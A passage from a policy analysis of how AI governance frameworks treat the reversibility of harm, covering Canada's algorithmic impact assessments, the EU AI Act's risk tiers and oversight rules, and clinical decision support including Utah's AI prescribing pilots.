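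According to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the immigration department released an assessment in September 2023 of two tools for processing work permit applications from people already in the country. One handles graduates of Canadian institutions and the other handles permit extensions. The tools apply rules written by staff and use no machine learning. In routine cases, they can find an applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for any other reason to bar the applicant from Canada and makes the final decision. They send more complex cases to officers for full processing.

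Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the system 52 of 126 points, or 41%, which is Level II. The department answered that the decisions had very high stakes, which added four points. It rated the effects as "Reversible", which added one point, and said that some could last for months and others longer, which added two.

It explains that people whose applications it refuses have 90 days to reapply and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and that it approves many people it has refused before. These points suggest that a refusal is reversible in principle, and the last is some evidence that refusals are also reversed in practice. But the answer doesn't include the share of wrongly refused applicants who eventually get a permit, or how long they wait. A graduate who loses a job offer while waiting may not get it back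 even if the permit is later approved.

IRCC also argues that the tools can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so they don't cause negative effects themselves. This is a better reason for trusting them, but it has little to do with reversibility. It also leaves out the errors the tools can make. They might send a simple application to the slower queue, and the applicant can't recover the lost weeks even if an officer later approves it. They might also find an ineligible applicant eligible, and the mistake would stand unless the officer noticed it.

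The department trains officers not to let the sorting influence them, and it monitors whether they reach the same positive findings as the tools. Agreement is good evidence only if officers form their view independently, because automation bias would also produce agreement if they had already seen the tool's finding.

If IRCC had called the effects irreversible and perpetual, the score would have risen to 57, or 45%, and the system would have stayed at Level II. Reaching Level III would also have required higher answers to the questions about people's rights, health and other interests. IRCC answered "little to no impact" to all of those, largely because the tools can't refuse anyone. With the highest answer to all of these questions, the score would have been 72, or 57%.

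The ban on automated refusals therefore protects applicants more than the answer about reversibility does. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states IRCC's general policy that none of its AI tools can make or recommend refusals. The department relies more on automation for findings in an applicant's favour and leaves the harmful outcome, refusal, to a person. An organisation can apply such a rule without estimating how reversible a refusal is.

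### An employment insurance system

The second assessment concerns a machine-learning model for employment insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. New information about a past claim can mean that the benefit was too high or too low, so officers have to recalculate it. This creates about 300,000 pieces of work a year, and created more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. For claims that have ended or gone dormant, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the files for which the model predicts no change.

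In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada rated the effects "Reversible" and most likely brief, for one point each. Asked on the form for its reason, the department wrote a paragraph saying that the model would reduce the backlog and free officers for more important work. The paragraph, which the department had already used to answer several other questions, doesn't explain how anyone would reverse a mistake.

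The system scored 30 of 126 points (23.8%), which put it at Level I. Three more points would have raised it to 26.2% and Level II, so the answer on reversibility alone could have decided the level. Level II would have required a review by at least one expert and a notice to clients about the automated system, neither of which Level I required under the rules at the time.

"Reversible" may still correctly describe what officials can do. The department says that an officer will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, and that staff check a random selection of the files in which the model predicts no change. But the department also describes the worst case, in which the model wrongly predicts no change for someone who was owed a higher benefit. That person's claim has already ended, and they have little reason to ask for a recalculation because they may never learn that one was needed.

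The department reports that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. If this means that one closed file in ten is wrong, closing 10,000 files would leave 1,000 errors, some of them in the claimant's favour. A random check of, say, 5% of the files would find about 50 of them. Unless claimants came forward, the other 950 would remain, even though an officer could have corrected every one.

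The questionnaire asked whether the effects were reversible but not how likely anyone was to reverse them. The fourth review proposed some changes that would help, such as a notice to clients at every level, including Level I, and a new question about the impact of "individuals being wrongfully included or overlooked by the system", which covers errors directly. The draft directive also requires ways of challenging a decision to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". A right to ask for a recalculation wouldn't meet that standard if claimants didn't know they had a reason to use it.

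### Self-assessment and its checks

Departments have an interest in a low score because a higher level brings more reviews and approvals. Even an honest official who believes in a project can easily choose "Reversible" over a more cautious answer. The older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* gave an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes for the whole form, which isn't long enough to find out what happened to people after past mistakes.

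*Assembling Accountability* (2023), a report on impact assessments in fields from the environment to privacy, warns that "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics" may keep assessments from helping people measure or contest harms. The warning concerns algorithmic impact assessments in general, but the employment insurance form is a good example because it gives no argument for its answer on reversibility that a reader could dispute.

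*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper from 2018, when the tool was still in development, lists protection for the organisation among the merits of impact assessments. As a "best-efforts obligation", they are evidence of due diligence and can limit liability. That gives departments a reason to complete the form, but not necessarily to look hard for answers that would raise the score.

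The government has responded by adding checks while leaving the scoring to departments. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the designers have repeatedly re-evaluated the process and updated its criteria. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) already listed peer review among the challenges. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and sign a report confirming that the system complies with the directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of these reports. Peer reviewers would have to examine the assessment as well as the system.

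Publication is also a check, because anyone can read the employment insurance form and see that the reason given doesn't fit the answer. But outsiders can judge only what the department has written down, and they may find it after the system has started deciding cases.

Peer review of the assessment is probably the most useful of these changes, because an expert could ask why a department thinks its errors are reversible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows departments to use experts from other government institutions or outside vendors, so the reviewers don't have to be wholly independent. A more serious problem is that only systems at Level II and above need peer review, so a department that scores its system too low can avoid the review that might have found the mistake. The employment insurance system scored three points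 below Level II and needed no peer review. Approval by the assistant deputy minister doesn't solve this problem, because that official runs the program that would use the system.

A department could support its answer on reversibility with records it may already have. For a sample of past errors, it could report how many were found, how long each took to correct and what the affected person had lost by then. The draft directive's requirement to document complaints and overrides would make such figures easier to collect. These figures would miss errors that nobody noticed, so the department would also need to recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

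## The EU AI Act and its presumption about harm

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists uses of AI that lawmakers consider risky, whereas Canada gives each system a points score. The Act puts duties on the organisations that supply or use systems for the listed purposes. Reversibility plays almost no part in deciding which uses are listed. It is one of eleven criteria that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider when it adds uses to the list, and under that criterion harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

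### Tiers based on intended use

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four tiers. The first consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The third covers some other systems, such as chatbots, where companies mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The fourth covers the rest, which the Act leaves unregulated.

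A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is for. The first route applies when EU law already requires an outside body to check a product, as it does for some medical devices, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. The second applies to the particular uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration.

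Classification under Annex III depends on the purpose that the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider has to assess this before putting the system on the market, so it settles the risk tier before the system makes any decisions. A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them.

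The Act therefore classes a system that marks exams as high-risk, even at a school where teachers can change any mark the next day. It does not class an AI agent that manages a photo studio's storage as high-risk, even if the agent can permanently delete the only copy of someone's wedding pictures. The high-risk category also leaves out systems that assess only companies for loans, although a company that goes bankrupt after being wrongly refused a loan may never reopen.

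The product route also leaves out reversibility and instead depends on whether a component has a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 amendment under which AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a machine's speed to save electricity would normally stay outside the high-risk tier unless a fault could injure the operator.

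### The reversibility criterion in Article 7

The Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page, the use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission couldn't add the photo studio's agent this way, however permanent its deletions, because storing photos isn't in any of the eight areas.

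The Commission assesses the risk using eleven criteria, including how many people a system could harm and how severely, whether they can opt out, and how much benefit the system brings. Point (i) covers how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. It adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Nobody can rebut this presumption with evidence, so it works more like a definition.

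The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had a narrower version. It listed eight criteria, and its presumption that outcomes "shall not be considered as easily reversible" covered only those affecting people's health or safety, not fundamental rights. It didn't mention correction or technical solutions.

Under the 2021 wording, the Commission would have had to treat an injury caused by a faulty traffic system as hard to reverse, but it could still have asked how easily a school could correct a wrong admission decision. Under the final wording, it must also treat the admission decision as hard to reverse if it harmed the child's right to education.

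A good argument for including rights is that restoring a person's position doesn't always restore what the right protects. If an employer's AI system rejects an applicant because of their ethnicity, the employer can offer them the job a week later, but the applicant has still suffered discrimination.

### What the presumption leaves to compare

Because of the extension, the reversibility criterion can do little to distinguish one harmful use from another. The Commission considers reversibility only to judge whether a use risks harming health, safety or fundamental rights, and the presumption treats every outcome that harms them the same way.

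Suppose an AI system gives 3,000 pupils exam marks that are too low. In one region, staff notice within a day and correct the marks before anyone has used them. In another, staff notice in October, after universities have given the places to other applicants. If both errors harmed the pupils' right to education, neither counts as easily reversible under the Act, although the first did almost no lasting damage.

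The Commission could still distinguish the two cases. It could say that both were hard to reverse but the second was harder, since the criterion is the "extent" to which an outcome is reversible and the presumption only rules out treating the outcome as easily reversible. Or it could say that a mark corrected within a day had no adverse impact, so the presumption never applied. That second approach would still depend on reversibility, because the Commission would have to decide how long a wrong mark must stand before it harms someone's rights, which Article 7 doesn't specify.

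In the invoice formula, *r* is the share of the loss that a reversal recovers. The presumption implies that *r* is low for every harmful outcome, so uses of AI can differ in how likely and how large the harm is, but hardly at all in how much of it someone can repair.

Two other criteria partly make up for this. Point (d) covers how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision that may lead to harm. Point (k) covers whether existing EU law gives people effective redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages", so the prospect of suing for money doesn't make a use look safer. This is stricter than Singapore's 2020 framework, which linked reversibility to recourse.

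The presumption also prevents the error in Canada's questionnaire, which scores unknown effects as "Reversible". Under Article 7, a company can't argue that its system is low-risk because dissatisfied people can appeal, or because an engineer could restore the old record. The Commission applies the same criteria when it considers taking a use off the list. It may remove the use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

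An organisation gets no credit under this criterion for finding and correcting its errors quickly, even if that cuts the lasting harm by nine-tenths. This would be a serious flaw in a rule for choosing which decisions to review, but it matters less in a rule for choosing which kinds of system need safeguards, because quick correction is one of the safeguards the Act is meant to produce.

Although the ability to correct a harmful outcome changes little under Article 7, the Act does use irreversibility to separate cases in its rules on serious incidents. Providers must report these incidents, and a disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies if it is "serious and irreversible". Read literally, this wording would exclude a city-wide power cut that engineers repair after five hours, unless somebody died or suffered serious harm as a result.

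### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk tier if the system doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. This exemption is closer to a rule about reliance. The table gives the four grounds for it, with examples based on the draft guidelines.

| Ground for exemption | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the assessor |
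| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing that a teacher's grading has been inconsistent | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

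As the examples show, the European Commission considers a specific recommendation decisive enough to rule out the exemption, even though the system only advises. Only general information, such as the text of a law, counts as preparatory. This boundary is sensible because automation bias can make a recommendation close to decisive, as with the Durham police tool.

A provider can't claim an exemption by showing that errors are easy to undo. Under the draft, a system can be exempt only on the four grounds, with no separate assessment of whether it poses a risk of harm. Software that recommends benefit decisions would stay in the high-risk tier even if officials could reverse every mistake within an hour.

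The exemptions can also cover systems whose errors are hard to undo. The draft suggests that a system which flags incomplete forms, so that staff can return them to applicants, could count as performing a narrow procedural task. Such a system can greatly affect whether officials judge an application at all, even though it has little influence on how they judge it. Suppose it wrongly flags a complete visa application two days before a deadline, and the applicant gets the form back a week later. The applicant has missed the deadline, and nobody has assessed the application. An official may be able to accept it late, but the Act's test doesn't depend on whether the official can.

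No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The draft applies this rule even to the people making the decisions. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring would lose its exemption if it did so by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, just as Canadian departments determine their own scores. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly, but a company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has a reason to call its system preparatory.

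### Adding a person, or splitting the system

Under the draft guidelines, providers can't take a system out of the high-risk tier by having a person approve each output. A system that scores job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter reads the scores, so human involvement doesn't change its classification. At most, human involvement can help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. This rule differs from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

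Under the Commission's draft, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it does not change their high-risk status. This gives companies less reason to hire someone merely to click "approve". If a reviewer's signature were enough to lower a system's risk tier, a provider could avoid the other high-risk requirements, including those on data and accuracy, by adding a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

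The draft treats AI agents similarly. Suppose a public authority uses several agents to handle benefit claims. One converts scanned letters into text, another finds the relevant law, a third summarises the claimant's circumstances and a fourth proposes a payment. The first two might qualify for exemptions by themselves. But if the agents' combined actions serve a listed purpose, the Commission would assess them as one high-risk system. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the examination of a case.

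This stops a provider from dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking pieces. It also means that classification doesn't distinguish between the agents' individual actions, whereas Singapore's IMDA does. The two approaches are compatible because classification determines only whether the high-risk duties apply, while Article 14 covers how closely a person must watch each step.

### Human oversight under Article 14

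Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Article 14's proportionality requirement leaves room to consider reversibility, although the article doesn't list it as a factor. An error in a final exam mark, for example, carries more risk than one in a practice mark, partly because it is harder to correct. A company that sells exam-marking software could therefore let the system release practice marks at once, with teachers checking a sample later, but require a teacher's approval before it releases final marks.

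Being able to reverse an output doesn't restore a university place that a pupil has already lost. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since people who know about it can still accept a wrong answer. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could provide the right controls and training without finding out how many they catch.

The strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

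The word "separately" matters. Suppose the system produces 40 false matches and each reviewer would catch half of them. If their mistakes are independent, 20 false matches get past the first reviewer and 10 get past both, which raises the catch rate from 50% to 75%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 20 still get through despite the cost of a second review. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake when two people look very alike, so the real catch rate will probably be between 50% and 75%.

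The two-person check doesn't depend on whether a decision can be reversed. It applies to asking a passer-by for identification as well as to detaining them, although an officer who stops the wrong person can apologize and let them go. A system that helps officials assess asylum claims needs human oversight but not two separate confirmations, even though a wrong refusal could send someone back to persecution.

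The Act also waives the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The need for speed may sometimes justify this, for instance when police are looking for a kidnapped child and waiting could do irreversible harm. But a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, and the exception isn't limited to emergencies or to actions that officials can undo.

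### When the rules apply

Organisations don't have to comply with these high-risk requirements yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality.

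The guidelines are late too. The Commission had to issue them by 2 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*, but it didn't publish even a draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that a final version was due by the end of the year, but the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

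The May draft also came before the July regulation, so the Commission will have to update the draft's product chapter. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft relies solely on the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and the regulation has since changed that definition.

Because of these delays, nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works in practice. According to the draft guidelines, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Some older systems used by private companies may therefore never have to meet the requirements.

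### Whether harm can be remedied

Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using it. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and also to lenders and insurers for certain uses. They must describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

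The last of these comes closest to reversibility. But a deployer could describe its complaints procedure in full, and so show that the decision is formally reversible, without estimating how many people would use the procedure in time or how much of the harm it would repair.

The questionnaire for these assessments isn't final. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for deployers willing to test the draft on their own systems. Once the Commission adopts the template, deployers must use it and report the results to the national authority that supervises the market. The test would be a good opportunity to find out whether deployers have records of past errors to support their answers about correcting harm.

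The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, account for reversibility more directly. They judge how severe a harm is by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether it can be remedied. The UN human rights office explains the last factor as the limits on restoring people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before the harm.

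These factors distinguish the two exam cases, which are hard to tell apart under Article 7. Both errors affected 3,000 pupils, so their scope is the same. But the region that corrected the marks within a day could remedy almost all the harm, while the other could no longer give pupils the university places they had lost.

The word "equivalent" makes remedy broader than restoration. If a pupil loses a place on one engineering course but gets a place on another that is just as good, the harm may be remedied. This is often more realistic than restoring the original place, but somebody has to judge what is equivalent, and the pupil may disagree with the school.

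The Principles also deal with the recovery window. A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. If the second region had noticed its error in August, a week before universities filled their places, it should have corrected university applicants' marks before those of younger pupils, even if the errors were the same size. The AI Act's classification has no such rule, and couldn't easily have one, because a provider chooses the tier long before anyone knows about a particular error.

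The Principles have influenced how experts assess AI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers and traces the Act's impact assessment partly to the Principles. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Low ratings for other rights therefore can't hide a grave threat to one, a protection that Canada's points total lacks.

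### Fixed tiers or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for fixed tiers is that they don't depend on the judgement of organisations that would benefit from a favourable assessment. A provider of exam-marking software knows before it starts selling that the high-risk requirements apply, and so do its customers and the authorities in every member state. Nobody has to predict how often pupils will appeal or how quickly schools will correct their marks. Such predictions are least reliable when a system is new, which is when the provider has to design its safeguards.

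Many organisations also lack the skills for case-by-case assessment. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. An organisation that has to judge for itself may also give no reasons for its answer, as with the unexplained "Reversible" on Canada's employment insurance form.

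Tiers can also account for harm that is invisible in a single decision. A teacher who corrects one mark may reasonably consider the mistake minor and reversible. But if the software marks down pupils who write in a regional dialect, thousands may be affected, and few will know to complain. Mandatory testing of the whole system before sale could reveal this pattern, which people judging each mark separately might miss.

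The case for judging decisions individually is that the same system makes very different decisions. Suppose an authority has 500 hours to review 10,000 AI recommendations, of which 200 would be very hard to reverse. If it treats them all alike, each gets three minutes. If it spends an hour on each of the 200, it still has almost two minutes for each of the others. If the hard-to-reverse decisions need an hour, and a two-minute check catches nearly as much as a three-minute one, the second plan prevents more harm in the same total time. A single tier for the whole system gives the authority no basis for dividing its time this way.

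A fixed list also misses uses that nobody foresaw. The Commission reviews Annex III every year but can add uses only within its eight areas, and a new kind of agent may take irreversible actions outside all of them. Applying the list also requires judgement, and much of the almost 150 pages of draft guidelines on Annex III is about which systems belong in which category. Case-by-case assessment, meanwhile, can deteriorate into routine. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the nonprofit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against the strong temptation to treat Article 27 as a checklist.

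Most of the disagreement goes away if tiers and individual judgements are used for different purposes. A list is better for deciding which organisations must build in oversight, test their systems and keep records, because organisations shouldn't be able to avoid those duties by overestimating how well they correct mistakes. Once the duties apply, reversibility is a good guide to which decisions need a person's attention first, and others can check the organisation's judgement against its records. Article 14 allows this combination by requiring proportionate oversight, but the Act doesn't require anyone to rank decisions by how much of the harm they could repair. The Article 27 questionnaire could include this ranking for deployers to complete, without any change to the tiers.

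## Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat a particular patient. Simple systems warn a doctor that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. Others mark suspicious areas on a scan or recommend a treatment, and Utah has begun to let a few AI systems issue prescriptions themselves. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, no harm to health counts as easily reversible. Doctors need finer distinctions, since skin irritation from a cream and a cancer missed on a scan are both harms to health.

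### The regulators' matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, grades medical software by what its output is for and how serious the patient's condition is. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three degrees of reliance on the output. Output "informs" if it won't lead to action soon, "drives" if it guides the next test or treatment, and "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it more or less directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces the resulting categories, of which IV is the highest, in its *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*.

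| Patient's condition | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | II | III | IV |
| **Serious** | I | II | III |
| **Non-serious** | I | I | II |

The bottom two rows, for serious and non-serious conditions, differ in the risk of irreversible harm. A condition is serious if timely treatment is important for limiting long-term irreversible consequences, or if an accurate diagnosis is vital for avoiding unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy. It is non-serious if accurate diagnosis and treatment are important but not critical for limiting long-term irreversible consequences. The definition of a critical condition refers to death, long-term disability and other serious deterioration, most of which is irreversible.

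JD Supra, a legal news site, gives two of IMDRF's examples. Software that combines blood-test data to screen for a highly contagious pathogen is in Category IV because it diagnoses a critical condition. Software that photographs a skin lesion and tracks its growth to help a doctor judge whether it is malignant is in Category III. A system that prescribes cream for mild acne would probably be in Category II because it treats a non-serious condition.

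Software that only informs decisions about a critical condition is also in Category II. Under IMDRF's scheme, a smaller role for the software therefore offsets a more serious condition, much as it does under the reversibility rule. This works only if doctors use the output as background information. If they usually follow it, the software has a larger role than its category implies.

The matrix also grades the patient's condition, not the particular mistake. The skin-lesion software is in Category III whether it wrongly suggests cancer, which may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, or mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, which may let the cancer spread and kill the patient.

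### The US test for exempt software

In the United States, some decision support isn't legally a medical device at all, so it avoids the FDA's device requirements. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by a law firm, traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which sets four criteria:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
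- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
- It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program recommends halving a drug's dose because a patient's kidney function has dropped. The doctor can check this advice if the program shows the test result and the guideline it applied, but can only accept or ignore it if the program gives just the new dose. Meeting the independent-review criterion therefore makes a useful check possible, but doesn't show that doctors carry one out. Like the Canadian and European rules, the criterion sets no minimum share of the program's errors that doctors must catch.

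The exemption also does not depend on whether a mistake could be undone. The amputation system from the first section analysed scans, so it would be a device. A version that used only doctors' notes and laboratory results might be exempt if it explained its reasoning, even though the amputation would be just as irreversible. Software that analysed a photo of a rash and suggested a mild cream would not be exempt.

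### Decisions that leave no time for review

Some decisions give a doctor no time to review the software's advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance counted time-critical use, along with a high level of automation, against exempting software from device oversight as decision support. The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the new version drops that discussion, which widens the range of software that can be exempt. But the law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises companies to expect device oversight if their software "issues time‑critical directives".

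The two readings are compatible if urgency no longer affects whether software is "supporting" a professional but still affects whether that professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor who has three minutes to act can't review an explanation that takes fifteen minutes to read, however clear it is. The independent-review criterion is in the statute, so the FDA can't remove it by changing its guidance.

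Most strokes are caused by a clot, and a clot-dissolving drug can limit the damage if the patient gets it quickly. Others are caused by bleeding, which the same drug can make fatal. Software that mistakes a bleed for a clot can lead doctors to give an injection they can't take back, while the opposite mistake can delay treatment as the patient loses brain tissue. When a clinician can neither review the output in time nor reverse the result, the main opportunity to find errors is before a hospital starts using the software. Device regulation can require testing at that stage. Stroke software that reads brain scans already counts as a medical device, but the same reasoning applies to software that works from records alone.

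If software flags that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor can start antibiotics at once and stop them the next day if tests rule it out. Antibiotics have side effects, but a few unnecessary doses usually do far less harm than a delay in treating sepsis. An organisation that required a full review before doctors could act on any urgent recommendation would prevent some unnecessary doses but risk greater harm by delaying treatment.

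### Utah's renewal pilots

Utah has gone further than decision support by letting AI systems do part of the prescribing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is more reluctant to test a use when a wrong answer could do harm that is serious or hard to reverse. It has excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients from all the prescribing pilots so far.

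The first pilot, by the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

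Under that agreement, physicians approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review them all afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The original list of 192 drugs ranged from vitamins to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

Wrongly renewing a prescription can do far more harm with a blood thinner than with a vitamin. If a decision support system renews a vitamin by mistake, the patient can stop taking it, but if it renews a blood thinner for someone who has begun bleeding internally, stopping the drug a week later may be too late.

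Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter in April asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years. Each renewal looks reversible because the next one is at most 90 days away, but the harm accumulates if the next one repeats the mistake.

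The next day, the state refused to stop the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the company would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. These were good reasons to let the pilot continue in April, but they didn't show whether the later phases would be safe for all 192 drugs.

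The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs in the state's pilot. Flecainide would be removed from the list of drugs the system can renew. The system would ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding, including bleeding in the brain, about newly started drugs that interact with blood thinners, such as aspirin, and about recent or planned invasive procedures. It would pass any worrying answer to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days. The memorandum defends the pilot partly because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is inconsistent with asking for laboratory results before the system renews several drugs on the list.

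The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. It also changed the requirement for Doctronic to move to the second phase from 250 cases in total to 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. The office must still approve the move.

If 10 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners and all 10 had been correct, the true error rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The other 240 renewals would have provided little evidence about that rate. With 250 correct blood thinner renewals, the upper limit falls to about 1.2%.

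### The acne pilot

Nolla Health's system, which began treating patients in October 2026, starts new prescriptions instead of renewing old ones. Adults upload photos of their face and answer questions, and the system chooses a treatment for mild or moderate acne. According to the office's FAQ, it can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, or who have severe acne.

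According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the 500 patients in the next stage, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. The state's general description of such pilots differs slightly, with two independent physicians at the first stage, then weekly reviews, and finally monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

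Another renewal pilot, by Legion Health, has stricter thresholds for agreement with physicians, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Its system must pass patients to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality or mania.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Renewals | Renewals | New acne prescriptions |
| **Review before the act** | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
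| **Review of every case after the act** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| **Later review** | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| **Agreement with physicians** | A benchmark, with no figure in the original proposal | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

Nolla needs the fewest cases and the lowest rate of agreement, although starting a treatment usually takes more judgment than continuing one. The best explanation for this is its small list of creams. If tretinoin irritates a patient's skin, the patient can stop using it and the skin will normally recover.

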